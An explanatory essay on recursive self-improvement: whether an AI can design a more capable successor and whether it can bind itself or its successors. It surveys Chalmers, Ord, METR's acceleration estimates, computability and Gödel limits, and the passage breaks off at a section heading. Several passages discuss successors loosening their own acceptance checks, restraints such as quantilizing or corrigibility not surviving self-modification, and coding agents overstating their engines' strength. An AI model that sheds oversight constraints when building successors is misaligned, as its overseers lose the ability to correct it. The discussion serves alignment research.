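# Whether a superintelligence can build a more capable successor, and whether it can bind itself

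## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a more capable AI system, which then designs a more capable one still. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, ask two questions about this process. The building question is whether a capable system, even a superintelligence (one that far surpasses people at every intellectual task), can design a successor that solves problems the original system cannot, and whether this step can be repeated. The binding question is whether such a system can constrain itself or its successors in a way that none of them can later undo.

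For decades both questions were purely theoretical. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, described the field's fundamental open problem as whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself. Companies are now seriously pursuing this idea, and AI already speeds up the development of new AI models, though people still carry out some of the steps. But Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, finds it unclear whether an AI system could create a significantly more capable successor on its own. Conitzer tried this on a small scale as an ordinary user, asking an AI model in a single prompt to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The AI model did so without further help and, when asked, improved the result somewhat. The new model was far less capable than the one that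 trained it, as one would expect with so little computing power.

The two questions belong together because a builder gains power through a successor only if it can rely on the successor to use that power as the builder wants. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the builder's position to royal succession. The builder holds all the power in one sense, because it decides exactly what to make, but the successor holds all the power in another, because it is far more intelligent. The builder could try to constrain the successor, but the more easily a system can build something more intelligent than itself, the more intelligent the successors that the constraint must hold. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a practical form of this problem. A revised system may relax the criteria by which it accepts further revisions,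 so engineers have to recheck the old version's guarantees for each new one.

### Successors and chains

A successor is a system that another system builds to pursue the builder's goals. It can be a separate machine or a retrained or rewritten version of the builder. Rewritten versions are included because repeated rewriting could replace nearly all of a program's source code, and Yampolskiy asks what "self" would then refer to. He suggests thinking of such a program as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

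Demski and Garrabrant reach the same conclusion by a different argument. An agent that is part of the world it acts on has no special control over its future self, which is another part of the environment that its present actions shape. Whether it edits its own code or writes new code, it must decide now on a program that will later act in ways it cannot foresee in detail. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) therefore treats self-modification as delegation, in which the first agent must endorse in advance every judgement that the second might make. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) express the idea in terms of programs. An agent is a program p, a proposed change is another program q, and a gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects replacing p with q. The model is the same whether q is an edited copy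 of p or written from scratch.

In practice, a builder that makes a separate machine differs from one that overwrites itself because it is still there afterwards and can watch what the new machine does.

A self-improvement chain is a sequence of systems in which each one designs a more capable successor. Growth alone does not make a chain. Yampolskiy excludes a system that only adds more memory of the kind it already has, but would count one that engineers a faster kind, because the system must become better at improving itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a criterion that one could in principle measure: each system helps make the next one better at improving systems, so that a similar advance takes less work or the same resources produce a larger one, and these gains continue from one system to the next.

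*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvement in a chain can run through a whole research system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, so a chain doesn't require a single program that edits itself. People disagree about how much human help a chain may contain and still count. At an October 2026 event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group asked to list conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. Its members soon realised that they had to define the term more clearly. The clean case, in which each system does all the design work itself, matters most for arguments of principle.

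### What "cannot solve" means

The answer to the building question depends on what "cannot solve" means. It may mean that a system cannot solve a problem with its current abilities and resources, that no tool or successor it could build would solve the problem either, or that no program can solve it.

Suppose a weak chess player writes a program that looks several moves ahead along every line of play, scores the positions it reaches by a few crude rules, and picks the move that guarantees the best score. On a fast computer, this program beats people who would easily beat its author. The author could not win those games by their present means but could build a program that did, because they knew how to search for good moves and lacked only the speed to carry out the search.

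The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby raised the issue in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952). Within the decade, Samuel answered it for the simpler game of checkers. He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it. The program started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but no information about how much each one mattered.

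AI systems can now fill the programmer's role. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, write chess engines without giving them any chess knowledge. The agents produced 34 engines in 17 programming languages. The strongest, in Java, reached about 2096 Elo, which is strong club level. Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about three-quarters. Language models do much worse when they have to choose the moves themselves. *LLM Chess* (2025) rated OpenAI's o3, on a low reasoning setting, at 758 Elo. The two figures come from different scales, and o3 is older than most of the models that wrote the engines. Saplin, in *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, noted in September 2025 that GPT-5 could already beat an average player on chess.com. The gap between how well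 the models play and how well their engines play is therefore probably narrower than the figures suggest, though I know of no reason to think it has closed.

The same experiment bears on reliance, because agents that could build an engine stronger than expected of a chess novice could still badly misjudge its strength. For 15 of the engines, the agents wrote their own scripts to estimate playing strength. Acher and Jézéquel found that 11 of the 15 estimates were between 200 and 1,100 points too high. In the worst case, an agent rated its engine at 2481 Elo when the true figure was about 1403. The agents had run too few test games, with time limits that were too short.

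A chess engine, however, cannot build anything. The example shows that a builder can make something that outperforms it at one task, but not whether a system can make something better than itself at building systems, which a chain of successors requires.

If "cannot solve" means "beyond anything it could build", the answer to the building question is no, by definition. If system A builds system B and B solves a problem, then A could build something that solves it, so the problem is not one that A "cannot solve". The same holds if the problem is solved only by the hundredth system in a chain that A began. The substantive question is how much more a system can solve by building successors than with its present means, and whether anything limits this.

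One bound comes from problems that no computation can solve. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No program answers correctly in every case, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work of the 1930s. If some program H did, someone could write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. G then does the opposite, looping forever if H's answer is that the program halts and stopping if H's answer is that it runs forever. H's answer is therefore wrong when G is run on its own text, so H cannot exist. The same limit applies to any successor that is a program, however many generations separate it from the first builder.

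The result is narrower than people often assume. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not rule out finding the answer for particular ones. Software tools have proved, for example, that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. Even when a question is computable, answering it may be impossible in practice. One can find out whether a deterministic machine with finite memory stops by watching until it either stops or repeats an earlier state. But a machine with a million two-state parts has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number of about 300,000 digits, which is more than any physical builder could watch.

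### Proof, consistency and soundness

A builder that wants certainty about its successor would try to prove that the successor will behave well, and much of the technical literature is about what such a proof can establish. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated precisely enough that a machine can check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The usual example is Peano arithmetic. Its axioms govern zero, the step from each whole number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it.

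A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false statements. This difference matters a good deal for how much one reasoner can trust another.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent formal system containing a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Such a system cannot prove its own soundness either, since a proof of soundness would yield one of consistency. The theorem also provides an example of a consistent but unsound system, which is Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" added. By the theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot refute that sentence, so adding it creates no contradiction,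 but the enlarged system proves at least one falsehood.

The theorem does not rule out knowing that arithmetic is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the theorem is about derivability within a given system, and that for many systems a conclusive argument for consistency is possible from outside. Gerhard Gentzen gave one for Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a principle of induction that Peano arithmetic does not contain. A builder, however, has to reason in some system. If its successor uses the same axioms, the builder would have to vouch for its own proofs in order to vouch for the successor's. Löb's theorem, a related result, strengthens this obstacle.

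### Abilities, goals and constraints

A successor that reasons flawlessly may still pursue the wrong goal. It therefore helps to distinguish an agent's abilities, which determine what it can bring about, from its goals, which determine what it prefers, and from the constraints on it, which limit what it may or will do in pursuit of those goals. A successor can differ from its builder in any one of these while matching it in the others.

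An agent's goals are usually represented by a utility function U, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. When the results of actions are uncertain, the standard theory is that the agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility. This is the sum over outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of o given a. If a chess program values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0, it will prefer a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of losing, worth 0.6, to a certain draw. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) uses this framework to separate two changes that an agent might make to itself. It can alter its future policy, meaning how it chooses actions, or the utility function that its future self will use.

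An agent that passes its goals on to a successor may not pass on its constraints. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the quantilizer, an agent that limits how hard it optimizes by picking at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of a trusted set of options instead of always taking the best. They observe that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep this method when it improves itself or builds new agents. Its restraint lacks reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if it does not want to change its goals or its way of making decisions after examining them. Corrigibility, a system's disposition to let its overseers correct, change or shut it down, is a form of restraint that alignment researchers especially want to last.

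Self-binding is an agent's act of limiting what it will be able or willing to do later. A party guest can limit what they are able to do by handing over their car keys on arrival, or keep the keys and try to limit what they will be willing to do by solemnly promising not to drive. Both are examples of precommitment, which is self-binding by an agent that expects temptation or pressure to choose otherwise. The binding question concerns the hardest case, in which the agent may later be clever enough to undo the limit, or may build something that is.

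### Five positions

The statistician I. J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers are the best-known proponents of the view that a mind can build a better mind, which can then do the same. Yampolskiy has explored at length the opposing view that every chain of successors meets limits. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that a rational agent passes its goals on unchanged, because a future self that shares those goals is more likely to achieve them. The economist Joshua Gans and the legal scholar Peter Salib have argued that a capable AI would have reason not to build a successor at all, because it would face its own version of the control problem. The view that no agent can bind itself permanently has older roots in J. L. Mackie's discussion of the paradox of omnipotence and in the work of H. L. A. Hart and Peter Suber on whether a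 lawmaker can make a law that it cannot later repeal.

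## The case that a mind can build a better mind and repeat the step

In lectures of the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann answered an old objection to self-improvement, that nothing can build anything more complicated than itself. The reasoning behind the objection is that a machine that makes another needs a full description of the product and the equipment to carry out that description, so the maker should always be the more complicated of the two. Arthur Burks edited the lectures and published them in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

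Von Neumann's machine consists of a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape. The constructor builds whatever the tape describes. The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The controller runs both and places the new tape inside the new machine. When the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller, the machine makes a working replica of itself. The tape doesn't need to describe itself, which would require endlessly nested descriptions, because the copier duplicates it directly. If the tape also describes a component that the parent lacks, the offspring will have it. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some threshold of complexity can build only simpler machines, so a line of them degenerates, while machines above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so.

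That answers the objection as far as construction goes, but something still has to write the better tape. Von Neumann considered random changes to the tape, like mutations in living things. I. J. Good proposed that the machine could do the design work. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

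### Chalmers's induction

David Chalmers spelled out the reasoning in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). A machine more intelligent than people is better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed it, it can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to the machine it designs.

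Let D(x) be the intelligence of the best machine that a designer of intelligence x can make. The argument's one assumption is that a more intelligent designer can always make a more intelligent machine than a less intelligent designer can: if y > x, then D(y) > D(x). Let h be the human level of intelligence and m the level of a machine that people built, with m > h. Since people built it, m ≤ D(h). Since it is more intelligent than they are, D(m) > D(h). Therefore D(m) > m, so the machine can build a successor more intelligent than itself. The step repeats for as long as each machine builds such a successor.

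The argument is valid, but the steps could be any size. Suppose the first machine has ability 1 and D(x) = 1.1x, so every machine builds one that is 10 per cent better. Ability passes 10 after 25 steps and 100 after 49, and it has no upper bound. If instead D(x) = (x + 1.2)/2, the gains are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, each half the one before. Every machine is still a better designer than its predecessor, as the argument assumes, but none reaches an ability of 1.2.

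Chalmers built his full argument to deal with this difficulty. He used "AI" for a system at human level, "AI+" for one above the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far above that human as that human is above a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops a system from using its capacities, such as a disaster, deliberate prevention, or unwillingness to build.

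For the step from AI to AI+, Chalmers relied on an extendible method, one that people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates intelligence but is not extendible. Programming and machine learning probably are, because engineers can write better programs and train larger models. If an extendible method produces AI, extending it should produce AI+.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is an induction. Chalmers let δ be the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator, and assumed that every system in the chain will create another that exceeds it by at least δ. Because the minimum gain never shrinks, enough steps will close any gap in intelligence. This assumption rules out the chain that stalls below 1.2, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on it, so Chalmers had to give a reason to believe it.

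His reason is the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In the notation above, this means D(x) = cx for some constant c. The first machine exceeded its human builders, so c is greater than 1. If each machine builds the best successor it can, intelligence grows by at least a fixed percentage at every step.

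Chalmers considered several ways in which the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. Returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain yields 5 per cent in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after. Or intelligence might have little to do with skill at design. He argued against diminishing returns by pointing out that the gap in ability between Turing and an average person is modest on any absolute scale, yet Turing helped to invent the computer. This comparison makes the thesis plausible near the human level but gives little information about the hundredth machine in a chain.

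Chalmers also showed that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires only some capacity G, where systems with more G are proportionately better at making systems with G, and the other abilities people care about increase with G. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate for G.

### How a builder exceeds itself

Good and Chalmers argued that a builder can make a mind more capable than itself, but neither described in any detail how it would do so. Part of the explanation is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding the two factors took him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check them with one long multiplication.

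The same gap appears in a standard problem of computer science. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Otakar Borůvka published a method for finding one in 1926. By 1992, Brandon Dixon, Monika Rauch and Robert Tarjan could check whether a given tree was minimal in time proportional to the number of links. Finding the tree that quickly was harder. David Karger, Philip Klein and Tarjan did it in 1995 with an algorithm that makes random choices.

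A builder that can reliably check whether a design is an improvement can make up for poor judgement by searching. If one design in a thousand is an improvement and the builder can't predict which, 5,000 random attempts have a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one. The builder keeps the designs that pass the check. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, works roughly this way.

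Learning from data lets a builder supply a procedure for acquiring knowledge instead of the knowledge itself, as Samuel did with his checkers program. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method used to train current language models, combines search, checking and learning. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes how a model writes attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training then makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. More computing power helps by allowing more attempts, more training and longer searches.

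### When a chain accelerates and when it fades

The chains with limits of 1.2 and infinity are measured in steps, without regard to how long each step takes. If each step brings a 10 per cent gain, a tenfold improvement takes 25 steps, which is 25 years at one step a year and about two years at one step a month. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the length of a step affects a chain's outcome more than most earlier models implied.

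Those models, many of them inspired by economists, typically use the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is some measure of capability, dA/dt is its growth rate, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into further growth. If r is 1, growth is exponential, so A rises by the same percentage each year. If r is between 0 and 1, A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If r is greater than 1, A passes every finite level before some fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The equation would stop describing reality at some earlier point, but it could fit well until then.

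Ord objects that the equation makes every improvement feed back at once, whereas a real system can't contribute to research until it is finished. He therefore counts rounds of improvement and gives each one a duration, which he calls the generation time. He proves that capability reaches a singularity exactly when, over infinitely many rounds, the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in capability add up without limit.

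Ray Solomonoff described a chain of this kind in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers running on computers do all the work of making those computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, and the third takes half a year. If the pattern continues, all the doublings together fit into four years.

Faster gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord compares two chains. In the first, each trip multiplies capability A by 2^A, and the nth trip takes 1/n of a year. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so only finitely many trips fit into any finite period, and there is no singularity. In the second, the nth trip adds only 1/n to capability but takes 1/n^1.01 of a year. These times have a finite sum, so the second chain reaches a singularity despite its much smaller gains.

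Physical processes will probably keep the time between generations from shrinking towards zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades to design, and better methods of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, take months. An agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but Ord expects a fixed model that redesigns only its scaffold to run out of improvements soon.

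Ord finds a path with four phases plausible. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the time between generations falls and the growth rate rises. That time then reaches a floor, and growth settles into a much faster exponential. Finally, capability levels off because data, chips or algorithms limit it, or because intelligence itself has a limit. The acceleration in the second phase would be temporary, but a great deal could happen before it ended.

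Ord's analysis also exposes a weakness in the proportionality thesis, which assumes that percentage gains in intelligence have a definite meaning. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic scale. Measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same progress is exponential. The chain that never reaches 1.2 can be rescaled in a similar way. If each machine is scored by 1 ÷ (1.2 − ability), the scores run 5, 10, 20, 40 and keep doubling forever. This score would be natural if 1.2 meant perfect performance on some task, because it would then track how long a system could work between mistakes. The machines are the same on either scale, so whether such a chain counts as an explosion depends partly on what one wants the machines to do.

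Ord argues that the past progress of a chain of minds, each building the next, cannot settle where the chain is heading, because a singularity depends on how growth relates to capability at every later level. Ten successive improvements of 10 per cent could be followed by endless growth or by a stall at the eleventh step. Measurements can still show how strong the feedback is now.

### Measurements from inside the companies

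The closest outside look at such feedback is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

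The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. The estimate also depends on models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the trend to a single jump.

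METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. The doubling is fairly well supported, but AI's share of it is an informed judgement.

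If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), who is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment, works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, it must increase by the square of the speed-up, which is a factor of 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to 10. Anthropic staff informally put the figure at about 12.

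On these numbers, a tenfold increase in research labour only doubled progress. The proportionality thesis leaves out this kind of loss between one step of the loop and the next.

The size of the loss depends on how much computing power researchers had for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, tripling the rate of progress takes about 7.4 times the labour if compute stays fixed, but only three times as much of each if both rise together. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more computing power. When this increase is included, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli infers the increase from incentives, though, and METR's finding about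 training compute does not settle whether it happened, because computing power for experiments is a separate quantity.

The disagreement bears on whether the chain can speed up by itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which yields better AI. On a strict bottleneck view, extra labour achieves little unless computing power grows with it. Davidson takes the doubling as evidence against that view because he understands that labour had accelerated and compute had not. The evidence is weaker if Tadepalli is right that compute for experiments rose too. Davidson also thinks that a compute bottleneck could still appear later, and that some new algorithms may help only in larger training runs. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, but far from inevitable.

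OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates vary widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports a success rate of 79 per cent at monitoring training runs and a failure rate of 75 per cent at writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. If a project needed five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46 per cent chance of success, and nobody repaired the failures, only about one project in fifty would finish. Agents that can detect their own failures and retry would do much better, so the outcome again depends on checking.

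Research also requires good judgement about which experiments to run. To measure this separately from coding skill, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models propose experiments and interpret the results while the same coding agent carried out every experiment. Under the same conditions, 24 experts attempted its eight new tasks, which included selecting training data and defending models against adversarial prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert on each task, so it could match that expert's result with less than half the compute. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. For some tasks the best expert may have been the better of only two, which makes the human benchmark somewhat easier to beat. Even so, the result is good evidence that AI contributes more than fast coding to AI research.

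### Who closes the loop

TasteVal gives the model the problem to solve. *rTaste* (2026), a benchmark from about the same time, contrasts this with its own design, in which agents read a paper and decide for themselves what to test next. An unaided chain of successors would also need that skill, and sceptics think current systems fall short in it.

Salvaggio argues that recent gains are concentrated in coding, mathematics and other work where a program can verify the answer. Every automated improvement loop uses some signal in place of human judgement, and on this view the loop can be no better than that signal. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The agents had to design a study, run it and evaluate the findings, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents could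 do the engineering, but they used feedback poorly and kept following approaches that had plainly failed instead of starting again. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, where repetition amplifies noise.

People still make the decisions the loop depends on. OpenAI wrote in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still choose its research agenda and which findings to follow up, and make the decisions about scaling up, pausing and releasing systems. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life", as Bot Mutiny recounts. Lambert had already argued in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026) that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden takeoff.

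This reply is right about the present but weaker as a forecast, because the share of the work that needs people has been shrinking fast. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of a few hours doubled in seven months. The NeurIPS experiment shows what one set of agents could not do in 2026, but it does not suggest a permanent barrier. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

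AI systems now contribute substantially to the design of better AI systems, and their contribution is growing. This supports one step of Chalmers's induction, but nobody has yet run a chain in which several successive systems each did all the work of designing the next. The claim that the gains would persist from one system to another without human judgement therefore remains an extrapolation. Progress can still be very fast when people remain involved. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace.

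## The case that every chain of successors meets limits

Several arguments conclude that every chain of successors has a limit, which today's rapid progress does not rule out. Yampolskiy gathered many of these arguments from physics, the theory of computation and the mathematics of information. Some of these limits certainly exist, but how much they matter depends on how far they are above today's systems.

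The physical limits on computation are far above what current hardware achieves. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, while a current AI chip performs roughly 10^16. Yampolskiy accepts that computers are probably nowhere near such limits, and that a chain of successors that eventually stopped at them would still look like superintelligence to people today.

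Individual tasks can have much lower limits. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw, so no successor to Samuel's program can beat a perfect opponent. For other problems, the known methods are correct but too slow to be practical. Most complexity theorists believe that this is unavoidable for some problems whose solutions are easy to check. Their belief concerns exact answers in the worst case, so a more intelligent system could still find better approximations or exploit patterns in the cases it meets. Yampolskiy therefore goes too far when he infers that a chain of successors could improve its answers to such problems only by getting more hardware.

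### What the first system could already compute

In a closed chain of successors A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, nothing enters from outside. A single program can run A₀ until it prints the code of A₁, run A₁ until it prints the code of A₂, continue to Aₙ, and then give Aₙ a problem. If A₀ can run any program and has unlimited time and memory, it can run this one, so in principle it can solve every problem that Aₙ can. No member of the chain can compute anything uncomputable. Coin tosses would not help, because a deterministic program can work through every possible run of tosses and add up the probabilities until one answer has more than half.

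Yampolskiy presents a version of this as a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a problem, the original program could already solve it. The proof uses "cannot solve" in the sense that rules out such improvement by definition. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, compares this reasoning to claiming that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

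The argument also leaves out time. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that a machine, once built, can run much faster than a simulation of it. A person who carried out one instruction a second would need about 32 years to do what a computer does in one second at a billion instructions per second. The weak chess player could in principle have beaten strong opponents by following the program's steps on paper, but no game would last long enough.

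A chain can go a little further if it can change its answers. In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam independently studied processes that give an answer, may revise it later, and succeed if they eventually settle on the right one. Such a process can solve the halting problem in this sense. Given a program, it outputs "runs forever" and starts running the program, then changes the output to "stops" if the program stops. It revises at most once and always ends up right, but while the output is "runs forever", nobody can tell whether it is final.

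Suppose a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Until the search finds one, each generation could pass on the answer "runs forever" and the record of the search so far. If no such number exists, the chain is right from the first generation, but no amount of searching will confirm it. The first system could have run the same process alone, so here too the successors add speed and endurance. Even this method fails on some questions, such as whether a program stops on every possible input.

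Input from outside the chain does not obviously remove the limit either. Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes the correct answer to every halting question. An observer who could not solve such questions could not tell whether the light was right, and would have to be built to trust it. No such light exists in a universe whose laws a computer could simulate.

### Adding axioms

Successors that reason by proof appear to escape the simulation argument. Let T(0) be Peano arithmetic, and let T(1) be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "T(0) is consistent". A builder that reasons in Peano arithmetic can write down T(1) exactly, because the new axiom is a definite sentence about numbers. The successor can then immediately prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which its parent cannot prove. The step repeats, with T(n + 1) adding the axiom that T(n) is consistent. *Feferman's completeness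 theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) explains that Gödel's second theorem guarantees that each system in this chain is stronger than the one before, provided they are all sound.

The parent could also print every theorem of T(1) by following the rules, but it would have no reason to believe them. It cannot certify the new axiom, since that would mean proving its own consistency.

Consistency alone is not enough to make the step safe. The consistent but unsound system described earlier, Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", proves its own inconsistency, because a system that contains Peano arithmetic is inconsistent if Peano arithmetic is. Adding the axiom that this system is consistent therefore creates a contradiction, and from a contradiction every statement follows. A builder with one false belief can thus follow the recipe exactly and produce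 a useless successor. The recipe is safe for a sound builder, but no consistent builder of this kind can prove that it is sound. (A builder that wants to trust a successor no stronger than itself meets a related obstacle.)

In 1939 Turing asked how far the recipe could go. One can pool the axioms of T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on into a system T(ω), where ω labels the first stage after all the finite ones. T(ω + 1) then adds the axiom that T(ω) is consistent. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (Beklemishev and Pakhomov, 2024) recounts Turing's surprising theorem that, for any true statement of the form "every whole number passes this mechanical test", some version of T(ω + 1) proves it. Fermat's Last Theorem can be put in this form, and so can the statement that a particular program never stops.

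The versions differ in how they describe T(ω). Stating that T(ω) is consistent requires a program that lists its axioms, and many programs produce the same list. Let S be the statement that every whole number passes some test. The program can be one that lists the axioms of T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on while testing the whole numbers one by one. If it ever finds a number that fails, it adds all the axioms of T(ω + 1), including the one that T(ω) is consistent. T(ω) would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. Since T(ω + 1) has the axiom that T(ω) is consistent, it proves that the program never finds a failure, and therefore that S is true.

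If S is true, the program lists only the ordinary axioms. But someone who does not know whether S is true cannot know this, and so has no reason to trust the system at the top. Turing called the theorem "of no value" because choosing the path already assumes that S, the statement to be proved, is true.

Solomon Feferman strengthened the recipe in 1962. Each step adds the principle that anything the previous system proves about any particular number is true. Along suitably chosen paths, such a chain reaches every true sentence of arithmetic. Pakhomov and colleagues regard this as a negative result. All the truths appear below a fixed height, so the height at which a sentence first appears does not measure how hard it is to prove. No single path that a program could describe reaches them all, because that program could then list every truth of arithmetic, which no program can do. Walsh (2021),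 in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, reports that some paths through all the stages yield every truth, but that even definitions far more powerful than any program cannot pick one out.

The gains are real along the paths that logicians consider natural, and greater height on those paths means greater strength. But Beklemishev and Pakhomov tried and failed to find a general definition of a natural path, so a builder would have to choose a path by judgement.

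This limit is real, but successors could improve a great deal before it mattered. Mathematicians usually work in set theory, which proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and most of their open problems do not seem to require new axioms. A successor that was better at finding proofs from the existing axioms would already be much more capable.

### What a description contains

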